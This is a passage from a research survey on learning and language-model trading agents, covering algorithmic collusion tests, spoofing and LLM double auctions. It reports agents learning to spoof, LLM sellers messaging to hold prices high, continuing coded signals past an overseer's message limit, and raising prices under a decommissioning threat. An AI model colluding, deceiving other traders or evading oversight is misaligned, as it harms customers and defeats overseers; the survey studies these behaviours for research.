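Cheridito and Weiss's agents made money against simulated traders, while the agents of Lejmi and of Mohl and colleagues generally lost money against recorded orders. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but the type of customer probably matters. Recorded orders come from people and programs that had real information, so a market maker faces realistic adverse selection. Lejmi cites Lalor and Swishchuk, who show that simulators that generate prices and orders independently make market making look too profitable, because they leave out trades that come just before a bad price move.

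Recorded orders can't react to what an agent does. Suppose a seller accepted the best bid of $10.00, but in the replay an agent bids $10.01 before that sale. The recorded sell order now goes to the agent. The trader who bid $10.00 might have responded with $10.02, but the replay includes only the orders that trader actually placed. If the agent buys a large amount, later sellers still post the prices they posted on the day. Small orders reduce this problem but don't remove it, since even a small order can lead a competitor to change its quote.

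Records are also often incomplete. Spooner and Savani knew how much volume disappeared at each price but not which orders traders had cancelled, so they had to estimate the agent's place in the queue. Polymarket publishes only the total volume at each price, so Lejmi had to reconstruct individual orders from it. An agent's profit can depend on these guesses because they help determine which of its orders trade. Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, adds that markets can change without warning, so strategies may stop working.

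Simulated traders react only in the ways their designers chose. Suppose the best bid and the best ask in Cheridito and Weiss's market each have 40 lots, and the rest of the book is empty. Tactical traders then have no reason to buy or sell. If the market maker adds 20 lots to the bid, the imbalance becomes (60 − 40)/(60 + 40) = 0.2, and tactical traders start to buy. Real traders might also buy, ignore the new bid or suspect a trick. An agent trained in this market learns to expect buying because it never encounters the other responses.

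Mohl and colleagues added learning agents to a replay of recorded orders. The agent that has to buy or sell shares can adapt to the market maker, but the 100 recorded orders in each step cannot. It would be more convincing to train a market maker against one set of simulated traders, then test it on recorded orders and against simulated traders that follow different rules.

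## Collusion and manipulation in experiments with learning traders

Customers pay more when learning market makers quote wide spreads. The spreads may be wide because the market makers have learned to punish each other for undercutting, or because they never discovered that undercutting is profitable. The cause matters to anyone who wants to narrow the spread, because a remedy for one may not work for the other.

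### Measuring collusion

Researchers often measure how far a group of learners is from competition with a collusion index:

index = (π − π_C) / (π_M − π_C),

where π is the learners' profit, π_C is their profit under competition, and π_M is their profit if they set prices together as a monopolist would. Suppose two market makers would each earn $1 per round at competitive quotes and $5 at monopoly quotes. If each earns $4 after training, the index is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 75 percent.

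A high index isn't enough to establish tacit collusion, which also requires strategies that punish undercutting. Researchers check for punishment with a deviation test. After training, they force one agent to undercut the other for one round, then let both follow their learned strategies again. Suppose each agent normally earns $4 a round, and the undercutter earns $6. If its rival retaliates and both earn only $1 in each of the next three rounds before returning to $4, the undercutter has gained $2 and lost $9. The prospect of that loss can sustain the high price. If the rival doesn't retaliate, punishment can't explain the high price.

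Many studies skip this test. *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (2022) checks only for high prices, so it calls the result "algorithmic cooperation" instead of tacit collusion.

Both measures became well known through *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), which studied ordinary sellers rather than market makers. Two Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for similar products, and each could see the prices from the previous round. The index was mostly between 70 and 90 percent. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their high prices, although nobody had programmed them to do this.

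### Market makers that stop short of competition

Calvano and colleagues' sellers learned in an easy market, where the same pair of prices always brought the same profits. But a market maker's profit from a quote depends on whether a customer accepts it and on what the asset turns out to be worth. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) tested Q-learning under these conditions, in a market based on Glosten and Milgrom's model.

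In each round, a new client wants to buy one share, which is worth $0 or $4 with equal probability. The client values it at its true worth plus a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of $5. Two market makers each choose an ask from 139 prices between $1.10 and $14.90. The client buys at the lower ask unless that price is above the client's valuation. If the asks are equal, the market makers share the trade.

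After each round, a market maker updates its profit estimate for the price it used, moving the estimate 1 percent of the way toward the profit it made. At first it chooses prices at random, but it soon relies mostly on its estimates. The probability of a random choice is about 20 percent after 20,000 clients and 0.03 percent after 100,000.

The competitive ask is about $2.68. After a million clients, the average ask over 1,000 experiments was $4.97, and every experiment ended above the competitive price. At $5, the two market makers together earn about 61 cents per client. A monopolist in this market would ask about $6.55 and earn 70 cents per client, so the index at $5 is about 87 percent.

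That is as high as in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, but punishment can't be the cause, because Colliard and colleagues' market makers had no record of earlier prices or trades and so couldn't respond to an undercut. Either market maker could also have raised its expected profit from 30 to 59 cents by asking $4.90 instead of $5.

The market makers miss this opportunity because the feedback is noisy. About 70 percent of clients refuse an ask of $4.90. Another 21 percent buy a share worth $4, which earns the market maker 90 cents, and about 8 percent buy a worthless share, which earns it $4.90. Most of the expected profit therefore comes from the rare sales of worthless shares. A market maker that happens to miss these sales while trying $4.90 will estimate that $5 is better, and once it has almost stopped exploring, it is unlikely to correct the mistake.

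The rival's changing prices make learning harder still. When Colliard and colleagues fixed one market maker's ask at $5, the other usually learned to ask $4.90.

If noise is the cause, anything that makes profits more variable should make prices less competitive. Colliard and colleagues tested this by removing adverse selection, so that clients' valuations no longer depended on the share's true worth. The variance of the profit from undercutting at $4.90 rose from 1.81 to 2.93. The spread narrowed, as theory predicts, but the market makers earned more per trade. Making clients' valuations more varied widened the spread, although the competitive spread should have narrowed. These results are hard to explain if the market makers were simply responding to risk.

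### More rivals and smaller price steps

In the competitive theory of this market, two market makers are enough to remove all profit, but Colliard and colleagues found that spreads kept falling as they raised the number of learners to ten. If ten market makers all ask $5, each earns about 6 cents per client, and one that undercuts the others earns 59 cents. With two market makers, undercutting only raises profit from 30 to 59 cents, so learners are more likely to learn to undercut when there are ten. According to *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), earlier studies of collusion in financial markets typically had fewer than ten agents and often only two to four. Their results may therefore exaggerate collusion in markets with many competitors.

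The size of the tick also affects competition. Suppose the break-even ask is $2.00 and the tick is 50 cents. Two market makers that both ask $2.50 earn 25 cents each per order. Undercutting would mean asking $2.00 and earning nothing, so neither has a reason to do it. With a tick of 10 cents, either could ask $2.40 and earn 40 cents. *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (Cartea, Chang and Penalva, 2022) found that a large tick obstructed competition in its simulated market, while a smaller one reduced customers' trading costs but slowed convergence.

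A smaller tick can fail to narrow spreads because algorithms converge more slowly when they have more prices to try. In Colliard and colleagues' market, a tick of $1 leaves 13 possible prices, and each market maker tries each of them at random almost 1,000 times. A tick of 1 cent leaves 1,399 prices, each tried at random about nine times. Reducing the tick from $1 to 10 cents widened the average spread, and reducing it further narrowed the spread only slightly. When the researchers adjusted exploration so that every price got the same number of trials, smaller ticks did narrow the spread. Reducing an exchange's tick may therefore do little to narrow spreads if traders don't retrain their algorithms.

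These learners also respond unevenly to changes in risk. Once the learners were trained, Colliard and colleagues raised the gap between the share's two possible values from $4 to $7 for 1,000 clients. Within a few hundred clients, the average ask rose from about $3 to almost $4 above the share's expected value. Reducing the gap to $1 did not change the ask. When profits fall, a market maker lowers its estimate of what its current price earns until another price looks better. Higher profits give it no reason to switch, even if a lower ask would now earn more. This asymmetry could help identify such algorithms in real data, because a competitive market maker would adjust in both directions.

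### Dealers with neural networks

Colliard and colleagues used tabular learning, which stores a separate estimate for every price. A neural network can generalise from one price to another, so it might find the benefit of undercutting sooner. *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets* (Cont and Xiong, 2023) tested two dealers that use neural networks to answer clients' requests for quotes. Each dealer observes only its own inventory and learns from its own profit, minus a cost for holding stock.

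Cont and Xiong trained 100 separate pairs of dealers, each for 250,000 requests. The dealers learned to shift their quotes to reduce inventory. At every inventory level, their quotes were on average farther from the market price than in a Nash equilibrium, and at most levels they were farther than the quotes that would maximise the dealers' joint profit. Cont and Xiong call this tacit collusion.

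There are two reasons to doubt that description. The dealers couldn't see each other's quotes, so they had no direct way to detect and punish an undercut. They also didn't discover high quotes by themselves, because Cont and Xiong first trained the networks to quote as a monopolist would. The dealers then had to learn to lower their quotes.

The comparison with equilibrium is also doubtful. In the model behind Cont and Xiong's benchmarks, a client can refuse both dealers. During training, one dealer always wins the request, so the pair can raise their quotes together without losing clients. Ignoring inventory, the paper's formulas put the equilibrium quote about 0.69 basis points (hundredths of a percent) from the market price if clients can refuse both dealers, and about 1.14 if they can't. The quote that maximises joint profit when clients can refuse is about 0.76. Dealers that were competing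 in the training market could therefore look collusive, because their quotes could exceed even the benchmark for full collusion.

The experiment does show that neural networks don't necessarily produce narrow spreads. It is weak evidence that dealers with neural networks learn to collude.

### Informed traders that hold back

Traders other than market makers can also collude. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied Q-learning traders that know more about an asset's value than the rest of the market. Other traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price by a fixed rule. The more the informed traders buy, the more the price rises and the less they earn per share.

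Suppose two traders know that a stock is worth $1 more than its current price, and every share they buy raises the price they both pay by 1 cent:

| First trader buys | Second trader buys | Price rise | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 33 | $0.66 | $11.22 | $11.22 |
| 25 | 25 | $0.50 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| 37 | 25 | $0.62 | $14.06 | $9.50 |

If each trader buys 33 shares, neither can gain by changing only its own order. Both earn more if each buys 25, but then either could gain by buying more. Buying less also makes the price less informative, because it rises only 50 cents toward the stock's true value instead of 66.

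Dou and colleagues found that their learning traders earned profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. One of the two causes they identify is a price-trigger strategy, in which traders treat an unexpectedly large price move as a sign that someone has traded too much, and respond by trading aggressively. In an example where each of two traders normally buys 25 shares, a trader that buys 37 instead gains an extra $1.56 in that round. If both traders then buy 33 for two rounds, it earns $2.56 less over those rounds than it would have if both had continued at 25.

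This strategy works only if the price reveals what the other trader did. When there are many random orders, they could easily have caused a large price move. But the traders still earned high profits in noisy markets, because they shared a learning bias against large orders. A large order that coincides with unfavourable random orders can lose a lot of money. The trader then avoids orders of that size and doesn't find out that they are profitable on average. Colliard and colleagues point out that their own market makers are similar, because they also set less competitive prices as profits become noisier.

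In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues deny in their abstract that there is any agreement or intent. The objection is reasonable for the learning bias, which involves no strategy toward other traders, but weaker for price triggers, which deter deviations much as an agreement would.

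### A learned strategy or a failure to learn

When learners stop exploring too soon, the result is what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent chooses what it believes to be best, and its beliefs are correct for the actions it takes but may be wrong for the ones it doesn't. Colliard and colleagues' market makers fit this description, because they correctly estimate what a price of $5 earns but are wrong about $4.90.

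Better learning often narrows spreads, which is the strongest evidence that wide spreads come from poor learning. When Colliard and colleagues kept the exploration rate from falling below a minimum, prices became much more competitive. Cont and Xiong cite work by Han in which experience replay, where an algorithm learns repeatedly from stored experience, also brought prices closer to equilibrium. Theoretical results support the same conclusion for at least some algorithms. In the market that Onger and Foscari studied, learners with no internal regret approach competitive quotes.

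But better algorithms might also be better at colluding. Cont and Xiong cite Hettich, who found that deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, reached collusive strategies much faster than the tabular method. Calvano and colleagues' simple programs also learned to punish price cuts, so slow learning can't explain every case.

Firms would not necessarily want to correct the failure. Colliard and colleagues let the market makers' owners choose how much their algorithms explore, and found that the owners had little reason to choose more exploration. Exploration costs money because the algorithm has to try bad prices. An owner whose algorithm explores more earns extra profit for a while by undercutting the rival, but the rival's algorithm eventually lowers its price too, which leaves both owners worse off. The owners therefore benefit from limiting exploration, even though their algorithms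 are not colluding.

High prices can also arise when two algorithms' estimates become statistically linked, even without punishment or a lack of exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this spontaneous coupling and find that it makes algorithms return periodically to actions more profitable than the Nash equilibrium. Suppose two market makers tend to change their quotes at about the same time. Each then learns what a wide quote earns mostly from times when its rival's quote is also wide, and what a narrow quote earns mostly from times when its rival's is also narrow. Both come to favour wide quotes, although a narrow quote would earn more against a rival that stayed wide.

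The evidence so far favours poor learning over punishment as the explanation for market makers' high prices. Colliard and colleagues still found high prices when they made punishment impossible, and Cont and Xiong didn't demonstrate punishment. This may be partly because researchers have usually given learning market makers little information about their rivals. A market maker in a real order book can see every change in the best quotes, so experiments with agents that can't see these changes may underestimate the risk of tacit collusion.

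### An experiment that found no collusion

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) report the opposite result in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making: Competition without Collusion*. They used PPO, a common policy-gradient method. They first trained one profit-seeking market maker, Agent A, without competitors. They then trained another, B1, in a market where A kept its strategy fixed.

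When the two agents traded together, B1 quoted closer to the mid-price and won 63 percent of the trades. Wang and colleagues took the differences in the agents' quotes and inventories as evidence that the two weren't colluding. They suggest that the agents couldn't collude because neither could influence the mid-price, which moved at random.

This explanation is unconvincing because market makers can collude on the spread without affecting the mid-price. The two agents never learned at the same time and couldn't see each other's quotes, so they had little opportunity to learn to punish each other. Wang and colleagues didn't calculate a competitive spread or force an agent to undercut. Different quotes are weak evidence of competition, since two market makers can quote different prices that are both far too high.

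Some of their other results suggest that competition was weak. When they put two copies of B1 in the same market, the average spread was 4.24, slightly wider than the 4.19 that B1 quoted when alone. The two copies made a combined profit of about 442, compared with 437 for B1 alone.

They also trained an agent called B2 to minimise its opponent's profit instead of maximising its own. Against B1, it quoted about 1.48 from the mid-price, while B1 quoted 2.17. B2 earned 234, more than either copy of B1 had earned against the other (219 and 223). A tighter quote was therefore probably more profitable than B1's, but B1 had not learned to use it. The difference in profit is small compared with the variation between episodes, but it fits Colliard and colleagues' explanation better than collusion or effective competition.

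### Rewarding dealers for tighter quotes

A trading venue may be able to change which quotes are profitable, even though it can't change how its dealers' algorithms learn. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, tested a rule that sends more customers to dealers with tighter quotes. Because competitive spreads also widen with volatility, the rule uses recent price movements to identify calm periods, when risk does little to justify a wide spread. Before the dealers quote, the venue announces how strongly their next quotes will affect how customers are allocated.

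In the main experiment, ten dealers each choose a quote between one and seven ticks from a reference price. The venue divides customers equally regardless of the quotes, except in about one decision in five, when it intervenes. A dealer that undercuts its nine rivals by three ticks then gets about half of the customers instead of a tenth.

Wu and colleagues trained 20 groups of dealers without interventions, then let them adapt to different versions of the rule. To test whether timing matters, they compared interventions aimed at calm periods with equally strong ones at random times:

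| Average distance from the reference price (ticks) | Aimed at calm periods | Random times |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in calm periods | 6.307 | 6.347 |
| Customers in volatile periods | 6.440 | 6.309 |
| All customers | 6.351 | 6.342 |

Customers in calm periods paid less in all 20 groups, but by only 0.04 ticks. Customers in volatile periods paid more, and the overall cost rose. A venue should therefore prefer this timing only if it gives calm-period costs more than 1.38 times the weight of volatile-period costs. The overall cost fell slightly in four of five other settings, so the trade-off may depend on the market.

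The link between a dealer's quote and its own share of customers mattered more than timing. Giving each dealer the share that another dealer's quote had earned raised costs in calm periods by 0.224 ticks. Dealers also quoted slightly wider spreads when they saw the previous announcement instead of the current one.

These comparisons don't measure the effect of having the rule, because both sides of each one include interventions. Wu and colleagues could compare the rule with no intervention only for dealers trained by MAPPO, a method in which agents choose their own actions but learn using a shared evaluation. In that test, the interventions reduced calm-period costs more than their timing did. For dealers trained independently, the benefit of good timing was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

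Stronger intervention isn't always better. Always routing customers toward tight quotes greatly increased the dealers' inventory penalties, probably because orders became more concentrated. A rule that reduces spreads by giving dealers more inventory risk could eventually discourage them from quoting.

Wu and colleagues also ran a deviation test in 400 pairs of simulations. They forced a dealer to undercut the others briefly, then let it return to its learned strategy. High spreads usually returned within ten decisions. The undercutter lost no customers afterwards, and its rivals hardly changed their quotes, so the researchers found no sign of punishment.

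The dealers had little to punish, though, because an undercut takes customers from rivals only during interventions. At other times, a wide quote is the most profitable choice even for a dealer with no strategy toward its rivals. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this design weakens ordinary price competition. In separate tests, 5 or 10 percent of customers followed the tighter quotes even without an intervention, and the timing of interventions still helped in calm periods. They didn't test markets where most customers already choose the best price, and a venue would probably find it hardest to improve on existing competition there.

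### Learning to mislead other traders

Learning traders can also profit by deceiving others. Spoofing means posting orders that the trader intends to cancel before they execute, in order to mislead other traders. It works on traders who respond to volume in the book, like the tactical traders in Cheridito and Weiss's market, because they can't tell which bids are genuine.

Market makers constantly cancel outdated quotes, and a cancelled order is spoofing only if the trader placed it to mislead others. If a learning algorithm's reward depends only on profit, money made by misleading others counts the same as any other money, so the algorithm can reinforce spoofing without any instruction to deceive.

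In *Learning Unfair Trading*, an early study of manipulation by learning traders, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) modelled a manipulator as a reinforcement learner to find out what makes spoofing attractive. They found that spoofing can be the best strategy for an agent trying to grow its portfolio. Because they set out to model manipulation, their study is better evidence about the incentive to spoof than about whether an ordinary trading agent would discover spoofing.

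Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) asked that question more directly in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*. They derived conditions under which a market maker's algorithm will learn to manipulate the book. The less the market maker minds inventory risk, the more often its best strategy is manipulative. This makes sense because a misleading order may execute by accident and leave it with unwanted stock. Manipulation can help the market maker return its inventory to its preferred level, or complete a purchase and a sale more often. Data from the Nasdaq exchange suggested that real conditions were suitable for an algorithm to learn this. Two market makers that both used learning algorithms could also learn to coordinate their manipulation.

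Whether spoofing is profitable in a simulation depends on how the other traders respond to the order book. Gode and Sunder's random traders ignore the book, so an agent would gain nothing by spoofing. An agent trained against traders that always trust the book may learn to spoof, and could still try it in a real market where suspicious traders make it less profitable.

### Training an agent not to spoof

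Spoofing is hard to forbid with a simple rule because the same order can be honest or misleading depending on its purpose. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) instead trained a program on examples from a hand-written spoofer in a simulated stock market, and the program learned to identify the spoofer's sequences of actions.

Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement learner trained only to maximise profit. It learned to spoof on its own, and spoofing was its most profitable strategy. In the last experiment, Byrd used the recogniser to reduce the agent's reward when its behaviour resembled spoofing and to influence which actions it chose. The agent then avoided spoofing and still made a profit, though a smaller one.

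The lower profit helps explain why a firm might not adopt this method voluntarily. The method also depends on the recogniser, which was trained on one hand-written strategy and might miss other kinds of manipulation. Byrd suggests that the method should work for any unwanted behaviour that a program can learn to recognise. Collusion would be harder to handle than spoofing, since a wide spread can come from punishment, poor learning or ordinary risk, and a recogniser given only the quotes might penalise all three.

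## Language-model agents in double auctions

A trader built on a large language model starts with whatever its training text contained about auctions, prices and haggling, whereas a reinforcement learner starts with no knowledge of trading. The language model's owner gives it a goal in words, such as maximising profit. Before each decision it receives a written record of recent orders and trades, which it uses to adapt to the market. In most experiments the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, so nothing the trader learns lasts beyond the session.

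A language-model agent can skip the period in which other learners trade badly. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) simulated ten households selling solar power to ten others over 100 rounds. Buyers could always buy from the utility at 20 cents per unit, and sellers could always sell to it at 10 cents. Traders using GPT-5 mini traded large volumes from the start, while traders using a simple trial-and-error method needed about 40 rounds to catch up.

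The researchers then tested a mixed market in which both utility prices rose by 7 cents. The trial-and-error traders kept bidding at their old prices and did worse than random bidders, while the language models' performance barely fell. This comparison favours the language models, though, because their instructions included the new utility prices. The random bidders also drew their bids from the new range.

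### Smith's market with 22 copies of one model

Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, gave Smith's cards to GPT-4 and reported that prices did not converge. They ran only one session of five rounds. Their measure of convergence seems to be the gap in cents between the average price and $2.00, so it can't be compared with Smith's alpha.

Struski and colleagues ran a more careful test in 2026 with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran ten markets for each model, with 22 traders in each market all using that model. Each market had five rounds of 300 turns. In each turn, the program picked a random trader that hadn't yet traded and showed that trader its reservation price, the best bid and ask, and the order history. The trader could then post an order or do nothing.

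The table gives averages for the first and last rounds:

| Model | Trades | Average price | Alpha (percent) | Efficiency (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20.1 → 15.6 | 47 → 67 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | $2.33 → $2.13 | 27.6 → 11.7 | 79 → 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | $1.94 → $2.24 | 24.7 → 28.1 | 83 → 72 |

Only GPT-5.4 mini improved fairly steadily, and its final alpha of 11.7 was more than three times the 3.5 of Smith's students. GPT-5.4 had the lowest efficiency, ranging from 36 to 67 percent over the five rounds. Struski and colleagues were surprised that the smallest model did best, but they didn't design the experiment to test the effect of size. OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since, which may perform differently.

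### One cent at a time

Most orders improved on the best price by one cent. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, it takes about 100 such orders to close the gap. If the gap returned to $1 after each trade, 300 turns would allow only three trades, which is about how many GPT-5.4 made.

The traders could have crossed the spread much sooner. Suppose a buyer whose card gives a value of $2.50 sees a best bid of $1.80 and an ask of $2.10. Buying at the ask earns 40 cents. A bid of $1.81 would earn 69 cents, but only if a seller accepts it before another buyer outbids it. If we ignore later chances to trade, the $1.81 bid is better only if it has at least a 58 percent chance of being accepted. GPT-5.4 traders mostly waited until the spread was almost zero, while Gemini traders crossed when it was about 50 cents.

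GPT-5.4 mini conceded on price faster as a buyer than as a seller. More than 90 percent of its improvements to the best ask were one-cent steps, while nearly 40 percent of its improvements to the best bid were larger than 25 cents. This probably helps explain why its average price stayed above $2.00.

The first order in a market also influenced the other side's opening prices. When a GPT-5.4 seller posted first, buyers almost always opened by bidding their own reservation prices, which left them no profit if a seller accepted. Sellers did the same when a buyer posted first. Both could have opened at prices more favorable to themselves and conceded later.

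Reluctance to cross the spread doesn't fully explain the differences in efficiency, because Gemini traders crossed the widest spreads and still ended with lower efficiency than GPT-5.4 mini traders. The instructions may also have encouraged waiting. Traders were told that the number of orders per round was capped but not what the cap was, so they couldn't tell how soon they had to trade. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer round might have produced more trades, but they argue that slow convergence is itself a drawback.

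GPT-5.4 was not compared with constrained random traders under the same rules. Gode and Sunder's random traders captured nearly all the gains from trade in their auctions, partly because they often crossed the spread by chance. GPT-5.4 may therefore have done worse than a program that picks prices at random within those constraints.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests why sophisticated traders could do worse than random ones. A market's rules can produce efficient results from naive traders, but the argument for this depends on their errors being independent, and copies of one model tend to make the same errors. If all 22 traders move by one cent, nobody closes the gap between bids and asks, whereas a few bolder traders could get trades started. Struski and colleagues used one model per market, so they can't tell from their results whether mixing models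 would help.

### The same models under other rules

The auction's rules can matter as much as the model. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gave four buyers and four sellers the same reservation prices under five sets of rules. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price, and the exchange then matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In the continuous double auction, each trader gets one turn per period, in random order. Efficiency in these two markets, in percent, was:

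| Model | Call market | Continuous double auction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2 | 89.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.3 | 80.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 35.2 |
| Average | 88.6 | 71.5 |

Three of the four models did better in the call market, where a trader only has to name a reasonable price and the exchange does the matching. In the continuous auction, the trader also has to decide whether to accept an existing order now or post its own, which may not be filled. This decision is harder than in Struski and colleagues' market because each trader gets only one turn per period and can't correct a cautious order.

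Buyers received 84 percent of the gains when only sellers could post prices, and 14 percent when only buyers could. The side that posted prices did badly, as sellers did in Smith's experiment where only they could call out prices. In Fruit Market, by contrast, the side that made offers gained at the expense of the side that accepted them.

### Sellers that can message each other

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested whether language-model sellers would collude. Five sellers whose cost was $80 per lot of metal faced five buyers who valued each lot at $100. Each could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. At the end of every round, the exchange matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each price halfway between the two. Each seller could send a message to all the other sellers in every round, unless the researchers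 turned messaging off.

The models were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025 and now several generations old. The last three rows of the table come from a separate comparison in which the buyers were a mix of both models. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 |
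| GPT-4.1, messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 |
| GPT-4.1, messages and oversight | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 |
| GPT-4.1, messages and pressure | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 |
| GPT-4.1, messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 |
| GPT-4.1, mixed buyers | $91.44 (89.57–93.22) | $603 |
| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude, mixed buyers | $89.37 (87.82–90.97) | $638 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mixed buyers | $88.63 (86.33–90.97) | $536 |

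Sellers that could send messages used them to coordinate. One wrote to the others in the first round, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now". These sellers' asks were higher and became more similar over time. The effect on trade prices is less certain, because the difference of $2.81 is small compared with the confidence intervals. The differences between the models are also small, although Claude sellers were more willing to lower their asks to get a trade.

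Messaging didn't increase the sellers' profit. Dividing their profit by their average margin suggests that they made about 43 of 150 possible trades with messages and about 80 without. They held out for high prices, and buyers often refused to pay.

An overseer model read the sellers' messages, and the instructions warned that colluding sellers would lose their trading licences. If the overseer found strong evidence of collusion, it limited all later messages to five characters. Some sellers kept sending signals such as "wait" or a single arrow. Prices fell by about $4, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the message limit.

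The pressure came from a message in which the company's chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that didn't maintain healthy profit margins. The message raised prices by almost $6, and oversight barely reduced them. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as stronger collusion, and the sellers did write about unity. But the message also said that management was tracking the average price of completed trades. One sale at $97 gives a higher average than twenty at $90, so a seller had a reason to hold out for a high price even if it ignored the other sellers.

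### Collusion or slow convergence

Struski and colleagues argue that high prices are weak evidence of collusion among traders that don't reliably reach the competitive price even without colluding. Their own traders couldn't send messages, yet GPT-5.4 mini's average price was above $2.00 in every round. They also question whether sellers cutting their asks by only one cent at a time is a sign of tacit collusion, as Agrawal and colleagues take it to be. In Struski and colleagues' markets, buyers and sellers both moved in such steps, so this may simply be how language models trade.

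The objection is plausible for Agrawal and colleagues' market, where even the sellers without messages made only about half of the possible trades. The researchers also started every session with asks between $95 and $100, so asks could stay high just because sellers lowered them slowly. But slow convergence doesn't always raise prices. GPT-5.4's average price was below $2.00 in three of Struski and colleagues' five rounds, and the sellers without messages in Agrawal and colleagues' market traded at less than $90. Slow convergence also can't easily explain why sellers used their messages to propose holding prices up.

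Another problem is that Agrawal and colleagues' benchmark, a "competitive price" of $90, is only the midpoint of the competitive range. Supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, because five buyers want to buy and five sellers want to sell throughout that range. A price of $96 gives sellers more of the gains than $90 does, but it is still within the competitive range.

In Lotfi and colleagues' electricity market, the price rose from about 14 to 18 cents when all traders used the language model. It was still rising at the end, although the researchers' equilibrium was 15. They suggest that sellers kept asking for slightly more because buyers' only alternative was to pay the utility 20 cents. But sellers' only alternative was to accept 10 cents, so buyers could have pushed the price down in the same way. The drift favours sellers for no obvious reason, although any price between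 10 and 20 cents balances supply and demand.

Agrawal and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini rate how much each seller's written reasoning showed an intention to coordinate. Repeated ratings of the same text agreed closely, but that doesn't show they were accurate. Reasoning may also be a poor guide to behaviour. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which the model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level, and concludes that reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion.

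A deviation test is more informative because it shows whether rivals punish an undercut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, adapted it to language models by copying a running market, forcing one agent to deviate in the copy, and comparing its rival's behavior in the copy and the original. Instead of an order book, they used two simpler markets, the two-seller pricing game from Calvano and colleagues' study and a market with informed traders whose orders move the price, as in Dou and colleagues' experiments.

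None of the prompted models punished a rival in the trading market unless instructed to. In the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished a rival, matching a 10 percent price cut in full, but just two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. Several other models wrote about price wars but never started one.

Tran and Yu found that fixed habits explained most of the apparent collusion. Expressing all prices in a currency unit ten times smaller shouldn't change how competitive a market is, but it changed the result in six of seven tests of open-weight models. In the trading market, models without a reasoning mode hardly changed their orders when there was more random trading to conceal them. The same pair of traders therefore looked competitive in a thin market and more than fully collusive in a deep one. Researchers can't distinguish such a habit from a strategy by testing only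 one setting.

When sellers in an order book can message each other, there is better evidence that they try to collude than that they succeed. A stronger experiment would give the sellers different costs, so that there is a single competitive price, and then force one seller to undercut the others.

### Training language models to trade

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to change the weights of small language models. Their method runs a group of sessions from the same starting point and reinforces the actions that earned more than the group's average. In the pricing game, what a model learned depended on its training partner:

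| Training partner | What the model learned | Response to a 10 percent price cut by its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup close to the competitive one | None |
| A rival that copies its last price | To keep prices high | None |
| A rival that often undercuts | To match the rival's price | A full match |

When paired with copies of themselves, the models trained with the last two partners both charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so prices and profits alone couldn't distinguish them. Undercutting was profitable against the model that had learned only to keep prices high, but could lose money against the model that matched prices. That loss was clear enough for the pair to count as an enforced cartel in only four of nine training runs.

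The models didn't learn to start a price war, although this would have been the best response to the undercutting rival. They tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities, too rarely for the training to reinforce it. Language models therefore still need to explore, despite what they know from text. Q-learning programs, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience.

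In the trading market, one model trained against a copy of itself learned to order a number of units equal to the value stated in its instructions. In a market with many random orders, this happened to earn as much as a cartel would. But the model didn't respond when its rival traded more, and it placed the same orders when it traded alone.

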